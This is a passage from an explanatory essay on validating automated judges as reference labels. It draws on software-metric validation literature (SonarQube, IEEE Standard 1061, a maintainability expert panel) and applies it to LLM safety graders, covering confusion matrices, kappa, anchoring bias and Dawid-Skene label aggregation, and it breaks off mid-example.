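# Validating automated judges as ground truth: software metrics and AI evaluation

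## Automated judges, reference labels and the ways of scoring them

An automated judge is any program that assigns quality labels without a person. It may label a source file as hard to maintain, a program as correct, or a chatbot's answer as unsafe. Software engineers have used such programs for decades, and AI developers now rely on them to grade language model output, largely because expert opinion is slow and expensive to collect. If a researcher treats the labels as correct and bases a finding on them, errors in the labels can carry over into the finding.

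In *The Type to Take Out a Loan?*, Graf-Vlachy and Wagner (2023) asked whether some kinds of people leave behind more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes to software more expensive. They measured the debt in each commit (a saved change to a project's code) with one program, SonarQube, which checks code against a list of rules and estimates how long a developer would need to repair the violations. A commit's debt was the estimate after the change minus the estimate before it. They compared these figures, for 2,145 commits by 19 developers, with the developers' answers to a personality questionnaire. They concluded that personality influences debt, and suggested that managers might consider this when staffing projects. No one judged whether the code was in fact hard to maintain, so the conclusion depends on SonarQube's estimates. Graf-Vlachy and Wagner acknowledged that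 tools for detecting debt frequently disagree, and proposed repeating the analysis with other tools.

In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) also used SonarQube, to compare Python solutions written by programmers with those generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran it with its default rules and based their answer to the title's question mainly on its output.

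Safety evaluations often work the same way, with a large language model (LLM) in place of the tool. A model in this role is called an LLM judge. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, "LLM-based grading models" read the answers to requests for forbidden content and decide which of them count as "not_unsafe". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate" and warns readers against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and data sets change. An answer's label can therefore depend on the version of the grader as well as on the answer.

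A reference label is the label a study treats as correct when it scores something else. Many papers call it ground truth, which can suggest more certainty than is warranted. A single-tool label is a reference label that comes from one automated judge with no independent check. The debt figures in the personality study are single-tool labels. The usual alternative is an expert panel, in which several qualified people rate the same items independently and the researchers combine their ratings.

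### Attributes, measures and labels

*A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, a guide to software metrics from the 1990s, defines measurement as assigning numbers or symbols to attributes of real-world entities, by clearly defined rules, so as to characterise those attributes. Here the entity is a file and the attribute is its maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand the file and change it without breaking it. A score of 7 out of 10 is a candidate measure. The guide uses "metric" for a proposed measure, and "measure" only when the number does characterise the attribute. By this definition, the number of lines in a program is a measure of its length but not of its complexity, although people have proposed it as a measure of complexity.

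To turn the score into a reference label, someone also has to pick a cut-off and label all files on one side of it hard to maintain, so files scoring 6.9 and 7.0 may get opposite labels. The labels may be wrong because the score measures something other than maintainability, or because the cut-off is in the wrong place.

The guide distinguishes internal from external attributes to explain why maintainability is scored rather than observed directly. An internal attribute, such as length, can be measured from the file alone. Maintainability is external because it depends on how the file relates to things around it, including the people who will have to change it. A file may be easy for its author to change but baffling to a newcomer. One could wait for changes and time them, but the times would also reflect the programmer's skill and the difficulty of each change.

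Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that studies typically infer maintainability from properties of the code, such as its conformance to coding standards, rather than from how much effort maintenance later took. Data collected after release can also mislead. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* relays a report from Hewlett-Packard that several systems with no recorded defects after release had never been used.

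Helpfulness and harmfulness are external attributes too. Whether an answer does harm depends on what the person asking can do with it, and the text alone does not settle that. Evaluators have to choose a definition, and they choose differently:

- *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts a response as harmful only if it supplies usable information that materially assists a harmful request. A broad discussion of the same subject passes as safe.
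- *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) puts six yes-or-no questions about each response to its judges. Whether the response is safe is one of them; others ask whether it refuses, whether it helps and whether it carries a warning.
- The benchmarks under audit in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) attach the label to a situation, so that the identical request can be safe in one scene and unsafe in another.

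Psychologists have faced this problem for much longer, with attributes such as intelligence. They ask whether a measure has construct validity, meaning that it accurately reflects the phenomenon it is meant to measure (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Nobody can observe the attribute directly, so the check has to be indirect. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) describes the classic proposal by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, which is to work out from theory what the measure should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be across settings, and then test those predictions. For a maintainability score, this might mean checking that it agrees with experienced developers, correlates with the time that later changes take, and carries some information beyond the length of the file.

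### Three kinds of automated judge

A static analyser inspects source code without running it and reports rule violations or scores. Santa Molison and colleagues show a nine-line program, written by a human, in which SonarQube found an issue of "critical" severity. The flagged line imported everything from a library that the program never used. This is a real flaw that a program can find by matching a pattern, but it is less clear whether it makes nine lines of code hard to maintain. Analysers also differ in how they turn such findings into an overall grade. SonarQube converts violations into repair time, while its rivals combine other signs.

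A test suite runs the code on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs, giving a verdict of pass or fail. Researchers who grade AI-written programs with test suites often report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt by the model passes all the tests. Unlike static analysers, test suites observe how the code behaves, but they don't measure readability or behaviour on inputs that the test writers left out.

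An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt that tells it to grade or compare outputs, usually those of other AI systems. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which contains the definition of a safety category, a general principle and detailed rules, then the user's input and the model's output. It ends with an instruction to reply with one word, safe or unsafe, so that a script can read the result. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses a single judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score every response on whether it refuses and whether it provides operationally useful harmful content. None of the models under test came from Anthropic, so none had a judge from its own maker. By contrast, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) uses a Claude grader to score the political even-handedness of Claude's own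 answers.

Much of the appeal of LLM judges is that they can assess almost any property that somebody can describe in words. Unlike a static analyser's warning or a program's test failure, however, an LLM judge's verdict has no rule or test behind it that a reader can look up.

### The confusion matrix

Suppose an expert panel has rated 100 files and found 22 hard to maintain and 78 maintainable. (The files are made up, but the split matches that of the Java files in *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024), 78% of which were maintainable.) An automated judge, Judge A, flags 15 files as hard to maintain, and the panel agrees on 11 of them. A confusion matrix sorts all 100 files by the panel's verdict and Judge A's.

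| | Panel: hard to maintain | Panel: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags the file | 11 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) | 15 |
| Judge A does not flag it | 11 (false negatives) | 74 (true negatives) | 85 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The common scores are all ratios of these cells:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that truly have the property: 22 of 100, or 22%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag: 11 of 15, or 73%.
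- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of deserving items that the judge flags: 11 of 22, or 50%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of undeserving items that the judge flags anyway: 4 of 78, or 5%. It equals one minus specificity.
- Accuracy is the share of all items on which judge and reference agree: 11 plus 74 out of 100, or 85%.

A judge that flags nothing would score 78% without looking at any code, because it would be right about all 78 fine files and wrong about the other 22. An accuracy of 85% is only seven points higher. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses an LLM judge to decide whether citations are genuine. In one check set, 88% of the citations were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%.

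Now add a Judge B, which flags 32 files, 16 of them correctly.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| F0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0 |

Judge B finds nearly three quarters of the bad files but has exactly the same accuracy as the judge that finds none. When one class is much larger than the other, accuracy mostly reflects performance on the larger class.

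F-scores combine precision (P) and recall (R) in one number. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. The general formula is (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. F0.5 sets β to 0.5, which favours precision. Judges A and B tie on F1, but A scores much higher on F0.5 because fewer of its flags are false alarms. Borg and colleagues prefer F0.5 for tools that warn developers about bad code, arguing that false alarms soon make people distrust a tool.

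F-scores also depend on which class is treated as positive. The judge that flags nothing in effect labels all 100 files as fine. If "fine" is the positive class, its precision is 0.78 and its recall is 1, so its F1 rises from 0 to 0.88. A high F1 therefore means little unless one knows which class was positive and how common it was.

Precision also depends on prevalence, so a precision figure from one collection of files may not apply to another. If the same 22 bad files were among 978 fine ones, and Judge A's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, it would still find 11 bad files but would now flag about 50 fine ones too. Its precision would fall from 73% to 18%.

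### AUC, kappa and alpha

Many judges produce a score and flag items that score above a cut-off, which users can change. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUC is the area under it. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen item with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen item without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC covers all cut-offs, a tool can rank files well and still label them poorly if its default cut-off is badly chosen.

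Kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two raters who both call most items harmless will agree often even if neither has read them. Kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their usual rates, and divides by the largest possible value of that difference. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses and agreed on 92.57% of them. But one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103, and at those rates they would agree on about 78% by chance. Their agreement exceeded chance by about 15 percentage points out of a possible 22, which gives a kappa of 0.66.

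Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among more than two. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. It can handle missing ratings, and on graded scales it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

All of these error rates are calculated as if the reference were correct, whether or not it is. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two safety judges on 400 answers: Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, and a judge built on a DeepSeek model. With Llama Guard as the reference, the DeepSeek-based judge misses 26 of 62 unsafe answers, or 42%. With the DeepSeek-based judge as the reference, Llama Guard misses 13 of 49, or 27%. Swapping the reference swaps precision and recall but leaves accuracy and kappa unchanged, and the four counts in the confusion matrix can't show which judge is closer to the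 truth.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions with reference labels partly from four model judges, keeps a "disputed" class but excludes it from its two-way scores. Those scores therefore cover only the cases where the reference label was settled, which leaves the difficulty of the hard cases unresolved. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) criticizes audits of LLM judges more broadly for measuring the judges against fixed sets of labels that nobody has audited.

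## What software engineers require of a valid metric

Software engineers were debating how to validate measures long before language models were used as judges. Part of the difficulty was that they used "valid" in two senses, which Fenton and Kitchenham (1991) tried to separate in *Validating software measures*. Informally, a measure is valid if it is useful and practical, which Fenton and Kitchenham thought almost impossible to test. Formally, it is valid if it meets measurement theory's conditions for describing an attribute with numbers.

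A score can be useful without accurately measuring what it is meant to measure. For example, a team might find that fixing the issues SonarQube flags keeps its project in good order, even if the score is a poor measure of maintainability.

### The parts of a measurement

In *Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation*, Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton (1995) took the formal sense further by splitting a measurement into parts that people can check separately. Meneely, Smith and Williams (2010), in *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, a review of this literature, describe four of the checks. SonarQube's estimate of repair time shows how they apply:

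- People need to share an understanding of the attribute. For one such as "psychological complexity", a researcher might poll developers and see whether they agree. For SonarQube, the question is whether the time needed to repair rule violations is what developers mean by maintainability.
- The unit has to suit the attribute. Minutes suit the cost of a repair. It is less obvious that they suit ease of understanding.
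- The instrument is whatever takes the reading, in this case the program itself. If a tool gets the definition of a metric wrong, its data are invalid however good the definition is.
- The protocol is the agreed procedure for taking the reading. People measure height from the feet to the top of the head, and do not count a raised arm. For SonarQube, a protocol would settle which rules to switch on and whether to include test files.

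These checks rest on the representation condition from measurement theory. Relations between the things measured must appear in the numbers, and the numbers must not show relations that the things lack. Length in lines meets this condition fairly easily, because a longer file gets a higher number and joining two files adds their lengths. A maintainability score meets it only if a file that scores 8 really is easier to maintain than one that scores 6.

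A metric's scale determines which arithmetic is meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. On an interval scale, differences do too. In degrees Fahrenheit, for example, the step from 50 to 60 equals the step from 60 to 70, but 50 degrees is not twice as hot as 25. A ratio scale also has a meaningful zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Graf-Vlachy and Wagner's debt figures are differences between repair estimates, so they require at least an interval scale, which seems reasonable for repair time. But if the minutes are used to measure maintainability, someone would have to show that going from 10 minutes to 20 harms it as much as going from 500 to 510.

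Kitchenham and her co-authors also advised against "artificially contrived scalars", single numbers made by combining unlike measurements, and preferred to report the separate values together. For example, multiplying the two coordinates of a point on a map gives a number, but nobody could say what attribute it measures. An overall maintainability grade that combines length, duplication and nesting raises the same question of what it measures.

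### Schneidewind's six tests and IEEE Standard 1061

Organisations use software metrics to assess, control and predict quality. The quality they care about, such as reliability, often becomes visible only after delivery, but a measurement taken from the code during development can stand in for it if the two are related. *Methodology For Validating Software Metrics* (Schneidewind, 1992) proposes six tests of that relationship.

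IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published nearly the same six criteria in Standard 1061, a methodology for software quality metrics (IEEE, 1998). An annex gives an example of each, using a complexity score as the metric and reliability as the quality factor (what people care about). Reliability is expressed as the average number of hours before the software fails.

| Test | What the metric must do | Example | Illustrative threshold |
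|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Vary in a straight line with the quality factor | Complexity and reliability correlate at 0.9, so one explains 81% of the variation in the other | More than 70% explained |
| Rank consistency | Put components in the same order as the quality factor | Components lasting 1,500, 1,000 and 800 hours have complexity scores of 3, 5 and 7 | Rank correlation above 0.7 |
| Discriminative power | Separate good components from bad ones at a critical value | Components scoring above 10 fail before 1,000 hours, and the others last longer | Significant at the 0.05 level |
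| Trackability | Change when the quality factor changes | Time to failure rises from 1,000 to 1,500 hours as complexity falls from 8 to 6 | Rank correlation above 0.7 |
| Predictability | Forecast a later value accurately enough | The forecast is 1,200 hours and the result is 1,000, an error of 20% | Error of at most 25% |
| Repeatability | Pass in a large enough share of applications | The forecast is accurate enough for 80 of 100 components | 80% |

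Users of Standard 1061 set their own numerical pass marks. Its text, reproduced in the lecture notes *Software Quality Metrics*, calls for five thresholds: for the linear correlation, the rank correlation, the prediction error, the confidence level and the success rate. The figures in the last column are only values that the annex assumes for its examples. Two organisations could therefore apply the standard to identical data, reach opposite verdicts on a metric and both comply.

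The example values are also demanding, since explaining 70% of the variation takes a correlation of about 0.84. In *A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics*, El Emam (2000) thought that code metrics were unlikely to be strongly linked to outcomes, because faults have other causes too, including tight schedules and programmers with colds. He still considered weaker links useful in practice. An organisation that copied the annex's values might reject nearly every metric it tried.

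The standard lets people use a metric that passes only the tracking test for tracking alone. This seems a sensible rule for reference labels as well, since evidence for one validity property does not establish the others. A study that sorts files into maintainable and unmaintainable relies on discriminative power, and one that ranks them relies on rank consistency. Graf-Vlachy and Wagner relied on trackability, because they needed the estimate to change when a commit made the code better or worse.

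IEEE reaffirmed the standard in 2009 and made it inactive in March 2020. The standard acknowledged that engineers had seldom validated their predictive metrics.

All six tests compare the metric with the quality factor, so somebody has to measure the quality factor first. Standard 1061 uses "direct" metrics for this, which depend on no other attribute. It presumes that direct metrics are valid and uses them to validate the rest. Kaner and Bond (2004) challenged this presumption in *Software Engineering Metrics*, using the standard's own example, mean time to failure. A word processor may rarely fail for a professional secretary and often fail for an occasional typist, so the mean describes neither of them. Two weeks between failures is also worse for someone who uses the program ten minutes a day than for someone who runs it around the clock.

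People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Kaner and Bond recall a word processor from 1981 in which the command "LS" scrolled by sentences but "DS" deleted the whole screen. Some users typed "DS" expecting to delete a sentence and lost hours of work. The manual documented the command, so the program was behaving as specified. Kaner and Bond conclude that every metric needs validation, including the supposedly direct ones. Their objection is, if anything, stronger for maintainability, which has no obvious candidate for a direct metric.

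### Is prediction enough?

Schneidewind argued that a metric should be validated in terms of the assessment, control and prediction it is meant to support. Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton replied that this was incomplete, because validating a predictive model is different from validating a measure. They accepted using correlations to study how attributes relate, but argued that a successful prediction can link two attributes without showing that either is measured properly.

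Kaner and Bond describe a teacher who grades students by how close they sit to the lectern, with 100 for front and centre and 0 for the far corner. The rule is consistent and produces numbers, but the numbers have no systematic connection to the quality of the students' work. If keen students happened to choose the front rows, the grades would correlate with exam results and might pass several of Schneidewind's tests. But a student could still raise her grade by changing seats, without learning anything. Kaner and Bond therefore call correlation a weak substitute for a causal model.

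*Validating metrics for ensuring Space Shuttle flight software quality* (Schneidewind, 1994) reported that the counts of statements and nodes were the metrics most closely associated with the number of discrepancy reports. That association may be all an engineer needs to decide which modules to inspect first, but it does not make a count of statements a measure of quality. Conversely, a valid measure can be inherently poor at predicting quality, as Fenton and Martin Neil later pointed out.

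The two sides were closer than the exchange might suggest. Meneely and colleagues found nobody in the literature who thought any of the six tests wrong. The critics objected to treating the tests as sufficient. Some of these critics, Briand, El Emam and Morasca, also held that a theoretically sound measure still needs empirical validation, because no theoretical model is guaranteed to be true.

Critics also objected to the 1995 framework's position on what a definition may require of an attribute. In 1988, Elaine Weyuker had proposed nine properties for complexity measures, including that joining two pieces of code should never lower the complexity score. Kitchenham and her co-authors rejected this property because it uses the relation "less than", which rules out nominal scales, where the values are only names for categories. They argued that the properties that define a measure should not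 constrain its scale type.

In *Comments on "Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation"*, Morasca, Briand, Weyuker and colleagues (1997) called this an inappropriate restriction and said the framework misinterpreted Weyuker's properties. Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton (1997) published a one-page reply in the same issue of the journal.

This dispute affects which scores people can reject on principle. If everyone agrees that a program is at least as complex as its most complex part, a score that breaks this rule can be rejected without data. If the rule is inadmissible because it presupposes an ordering, rejecting the score requires some other ground. There was little agreement about what complexity meant to begin with. In *Software Measurement*, Fenton (1994) identified a problem with Weyuker's list. Meneely and colleagues describe the problem as a mixing of incompatible views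 of complexity.

### Forty-seven criteria and two philosophies

Meneely, Smith and Williams set out to collect every criterion that researchers had proposed for a valid metric. They examined 2,288 search results and picked out 536 by title. They then voted on which papers to keep, which left 156 based on titles, 44 based on abstracts and 17 based on full texts. Three more papers came from the references of those 17, for a total of 20, many of them published between 1987 and 1995. They extracted 47 distinct criteria from the 20 papers.

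Some of the 47 criteria contradict each other. For example, Fenton wanted complexity metrics to be additive, while Briand, El Emam and Morasca said that additivity should not be mandatory. Researchers also disagreed about whether certain criteria were necessary or merely desirable. A metric that fails a necessary criterion is invalid, but one that fails a desirable criterion may still be valid. Passing a desirable criterion means that the metric can be used or interpreted in some particular way. Weyuker offered her properties as desirable, but Kitchenham and her co-authors treated them as if she had meant them to be necessary.

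A criterion is sufficient if every metric that meets it is valid. Meneely and colleagues found that nobody had offered such a criterion, although Briand's group thought Schneidewind had implied one. That finding fits El Emam's view that empirical validity is a matter of degree. He held that confidence in a metric grows as more studies fail to refute it, but that no study proves it valid.

Meneely and colleagues trace the disagreements to two philosophies about what metrics are for, though most researchers borrow from both. On the goal-driven view, a metric exists to assess, predict and improve software. It may have an ad hoc definition that makes sense in only one project and fail a few theoretical tests, as long as the project benefits. On the theory-driven view, a metric exists to help people understand software. It needs a general definition, and researchers should stop studying it if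 it violates the representation condition. Meneely and colleagues place five of Schneidewind's tests towards the goal-driven end and the representation condition towards the theory-driven end. They put repeatability in the middle, because repeated success is both useful to managers and some evidence of a general truth.

They advise choosing criteria by the metric's intended use, rather than applying all 47 or picking a few at random. This is a problem for labels taken from a single tool, because their use often changes. A company may adopt a static analyser to help its developers tidy their code, which is a goal-driven purpose that needs only modest evidence. If a researcher then treats the same output as the truth about which code is maintainable and draws a general conclusion from it, the purpose becomes theory-driven. The evidence that justified the company's use may not justify the researcher's.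 Kaner and Bond similarly argue that an imprecise measure can be fine for coaching among friends, but that validation matters more as more depends on the result.

### Four criteria for labels from a single tool

Four of the 47 criteria seem especially important when a reference label comes from one automated judge, because each addresses a way the label can mislead while looking orderly.

**Instrument validity** requires that the tool be correctly built and calibrated. Meneely and colleagues give the example of a tool that incorrectly implements branch coverage, the share of a program's decision branches that its tests run. Its data may be worthless even if the concept is sound. For a static analyser, one would check by hand whether the violations it reports exist and whether its estimated repair times resemble the time developers take. A new version with different rules is in effect a different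 instrument and needs a new check. The same applies to an LLM judge when its maker changes the model or the prompt.

**Non-collinearity** requires that a metric still correlate with the quality factor after one has controlled for confounding factors, of which size is the usual suspect. Long files tend to have more of everything, including violations and faults, so a tool's score may look informative only because it rises with length. The standard calculation is a partial correlation. Let *r*(m,q) be the correlation between the metric and the quality factor, *r*(m,s) between the metric and size, and *r*(q,s) between the quality factor and size. The correlation that remains once size is held constant is

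[*r*(m,q) − *r*(m,s) × *r*(q,s)] / √[(1 − *r*(m,s)²) × (1 − *r*(q,s)²)]

Suppose that a tool's score correlates with later faults at 0.5, and that size correlates with faults at 0.6. If the score correlates with size at 0.8, its partial correlation with faults, controlling for size, is only 0.04, so the score adds almost nothing to a line count. If the score correlates with size at only 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.42, and the score helps predict faults beyond what size predicts. The original correlation is 0.5 in both cases, so readers can't tell which case applies if a study reports only that figure.

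A simple version of the test compares the tool with a size baseline, a rule that judges a file only by its number of lines. A tool that does no better than this baseline adds nothing to the line count, though its labels could still be correct, since long files may well be harder to maintain. This matters for research because an apparent difference in maintainability between two groups of programmers may then be only a difference in file length.

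A metric meets the **non-exploitability** criterion if people cannot change its value without changing the attribute it measures. If a manager measures effort by lines of code, programmers can look productive by writing verbose code. In a hypothetical case from Meneely and colleagues, developers inflate a new security metric by pasting in dead code, and the designer has to revise the metric. A maintainability score can be exploited in similar ways. A programmer can satisfy a rule against long functions by splitting one at an arbitrary line, which may make the code harder to follow.

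Kaner and Bond, drawing on work by Robert Austin, separate two degrees of harm. Measurement causes distortion if it gives employees a reason to spend time improving the figures instead of working towards the organisation's real goals. It becomes dysfunctional if they end up providing less value than they would have with no measurement. The danger depends on incentives. A label is fairly safe from gaming when a researcher computes it years later, on code whose authors had never heard of the tool, but less safe once it decides bonuses or developers tune a code-writing system to score well on it.

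**Repeatability** requires evidence from several projects, or from across the lifetime of one. Getting the same reading twice from the same file is a different property, which Meneely and colleagues call stability and which static analysers usually have. A stable tool can still give labels that match expert opinion in one company but not in the next.

Schneidewind set no minimum number of projects for validating a metric, but he pointed out that people always validate it on one project and apply it to another, possibly after a long delay and with different products and processes. El Emam wanted evidence from different systems and organisations before anyone drew general conclusions. Standard 1061 requires a fresh validation before a metric is used in a new environment, and calls for the two projects to be similar in size, application and the skills of the engineers. Under this standard, a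 metric validated on large Java systems would need to be validated again before anyone used it to grade short Python programs from a language model.

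## How an expert panel produces independent labels

Most of the tests in Standard 1061 compare a metric with the quality factor itself, so for maintainability someone has to judge the code without the tool. For *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020), Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner assembled an expert panel to do this. Borg and colleagues later described the resulting labels as the most reliable available.

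Seventy quality analysts, researchers and engineers took part, from companies such as BMW and Oracle and from three universities. They submitted 1,976 ratings of Java code from nine projects, five open source and four commercial. The finished dataset covers 519 classes, each with at least three valid ratings. A class is a unit of Java code that normally has its own file, so each label applies to one file.

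Raters responded to five statements about each file: the code was easy to read, its meaning was clear, it was complex, it needed dividing into smaller parts, and it was maintainable overall.

Raters chose from four answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option, so they had to lean one way. Schnappinger and his co-authors left terms such as "complex" undefined because they wanted the raters' own intuitions. A formal definition, such as a count of the branches in the code, would have made the ratings depend on a metric.

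### Why the raters saw no metrics

The rating website showed the code and its location in the project, but no tool output. Although analysts use metrics in practice, Schnappinger and his co-authors withheld them because a rater might apply a threshold, such as one for class size, without reading the code. If raters had seen SonarQube's output, their labels would partly have reflected it, and a later test of SonarQube against those labels would partly have compared the tool with itself.

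Experiments suggest that seeing a metric's value can bias people's own ratings. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020), in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, asked 43 students to work through three Java methods and rate how hard each was to understand, from 0 to 10. The screen showed a made-up metric beside the code, which was always 4 for one group and 8 for the other. The sum of the three ratings averaged 15.4 in the first group and 20.8 in the second, a difference of almost two points per method. The groups did equally well on questions about what the code returned, so the metric had no measurable effect on their understanding.

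A follow-up by Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, had 256 participants, 50 of them professionals. Before seeing the code, some read that an expert system had rated its difficulty 3 out of 10, some read that the rating was 8, and the rest were shown no rating. On the harder of two methods, students' own ratings averaged 4.7 after seeing the 3, 5.3 after seeing no rating, and 6.2 after seeing the 8. The code's actual difficulty affected their answers more than the rating they were shown. Professionals seemed as susceptible as students, but this is less certain because some of the professional groups had fewer than ten people. Wyrich and his co-authors point out that showing developers a metric and asking whether they agree with it influences their answers.

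Medical researchers call it *diagnostic review bias* when the person reading the reference scan knows the result of the test under evaluation, and *incorporation bias* when that result is part of the reference. Incorporation bias makes a test look more accurate than it is, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

People also tend to agree more with a language model's labels when they have seen them as suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to assign themes to quotations from community conversations. GPT-4's own labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against labels from people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores can also sway LLM judges.

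Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls hiding the tool's output a safe way to remove anchoring, but one that leaves the expert without support. Schnappinger and his co-authors concede that code duplicated within a class is hard to spot by eye, so their raters probably missed some flaws that a tool would have found. Hiding the output still seems better for reference labels, because their value lies in being independent of the tools.

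### Which files the panel rated

The nine projects contained 15,714 files, far more than volunteers could rate. A random sample would have included few unusual files, which quality analysts tend to learn most from. The researchers therefore grouped each project's files into clusters with similar metrics. They used 162 metrics, according to Schnappinger's dissertation, *On Machine Learning Assisted Software Maintainability Assessments* (2023). They then queued the files in rounds. The first round took one file from each cluster, and each later round took about 3% of every cluster, with a minimum of one file.

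This sampling method favours small clusters. In Art of Illusion, a 3D modelling program with 470 files, the smallest cluster has ten files. A sample of 47 files drawn this way includes four of those ten, whereas a random sample would include one on average.

Metrics thus influenced which files the raters saw, although not what they said about them. The panel's final labels were as follows, with both "disagree" answers to the last statement counted as hard to maintain:

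| Project | Files in project | Files labelled | Hard to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgoUML | 1,904 | 74 | 15 |
| Art of Illusion | 470 | 73 | 43 |
| Diary Management | 131 | 11 | 2 |
| JSweet | 1,933 | 73 | 5 |
| JUnit 4 | 383 | 73 | 1 |
| Four commercial projects | 10,893 | 215 | 47 |
| Total | 15,714 | 519 | 113 |

The panel judged 78% of the sampled files maintainable and 22% hard to maintain. These figures are not estimates for the nine projects as a whole, because the sample over-represents unusual files and small projects. For example, the panel labelled about a fifth of JUnit 4 but only 4% of JSweet. A tool's precision on this dataset may therefore differ from its precision on a whole project.

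The hard files are also unevenly spread across programs. The public version, *A Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020), contains only the 304 open-source files, and 43 of its 66 hard files come from Art of Illusion. A tool could do well on the public data largely by detecting the habits of that program's developers.

### How much the raters disagreed

The dataset has 2,872 pairs of ratings of the same file by different people. In 73.4% of these pairs, the raters gave different answers to at least one of the five statements. Even a difference between "strongly agree" and "weakly agree" on one statement counts.

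To find larger differences, Schnappinger and colleagues added up the gaps between two raters' answers across the five statements, for a maximum of 15. The total exceeded five in 493 pairs (17.2%), an average gap of more than one step per statement. It exceeded ten in 36 pairs. One of these concerned a file that had both simple and complicated methods, and unhelpful variable names but good documentation. On a scale from 1 to 4, one rater answered 1, 1, 3, 4, 1 and the other answered 4, 3, 1, 1, 4. Both sets of answers seem defensible. In 24 cases, raters agreed on the four specific statements but disagreed about overall maintainability.

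Among colleagues at one company, only 9.9% of pairs differed by more than five. Schnappinger and his co-authors could not tell whether disagreement came from personal preference or from experience with different kinds of software. These colleagues might also have agreed more because they shared a house style. If so, a panel from one company would look more reliable than a mixed one, but its labels would partly reflect that company's taste.

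Later papers have sometimes misreported these figures. The original abstract reports significant dissent in "17% of the cases", and Borg and colleagues described the cases as source code files. The cases are actually pairs of ratings, so the share of files could be quite different. With exactly three raters per file, and therefore three pairs, 17% of files would be affected if all the large differences came in threes, and 52% if no file had more than one.

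### Combining the ratings

Instead of taking a majority vote, Schnappinger and his co-authors adapted a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for clinicians who disagree about a patient when nobody knows the right answer. A majority vote would treat careful and careless raters alike, and three raters choosing among four possible answers may each give a different one.

The Dawid-Skene method estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. It starts from a guess, then alternates between estimating the error rates from the current labels and estimating the most probable labels from those error rates, until the results settle. To estimate an item's label, it multiplies each possible label's prevalence by the chance that each rater would have answered as they did if that label were true, then scales the products so that they add up to 1.

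Suppose three raters, Ada, Ben and Cora, have each marked the same 40 files as hard to maintain or fine. The starting guess for each file's label is the majority vote.

| Who marked the file as hard | Files | Majority vote | Probability that it is hard, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 7 | Hard | 96% |
| Ada and Ben | 1 | Hard | 56% |
| Ada and Cora | 1 | Hard | 56% |
| Ben and Cora | 1 | Hard | 25% |
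| Ada only | 3 | Fine | 6% |
| Ben only | 9 | Fine | 2% |
| Cora only | 9 | Fine | 2% |
| Nobody | 9 | Fine | Under 1% |

By majority vote, 10 files are hard and 30 are fine, so the estimated prevalence is 25%. Each rater marked nine of the 10 hard files as hard, a recall of 0.9. Ada marked three of the 30 fine files as hard, a false-positive rate of 0.1, while Ben and Cora each marked nine, a rate of 0.3.

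Now take the file that Ben and Cora called hard and Ada called fine. The two products are:

- hard: 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.02025
- fine: 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.06075

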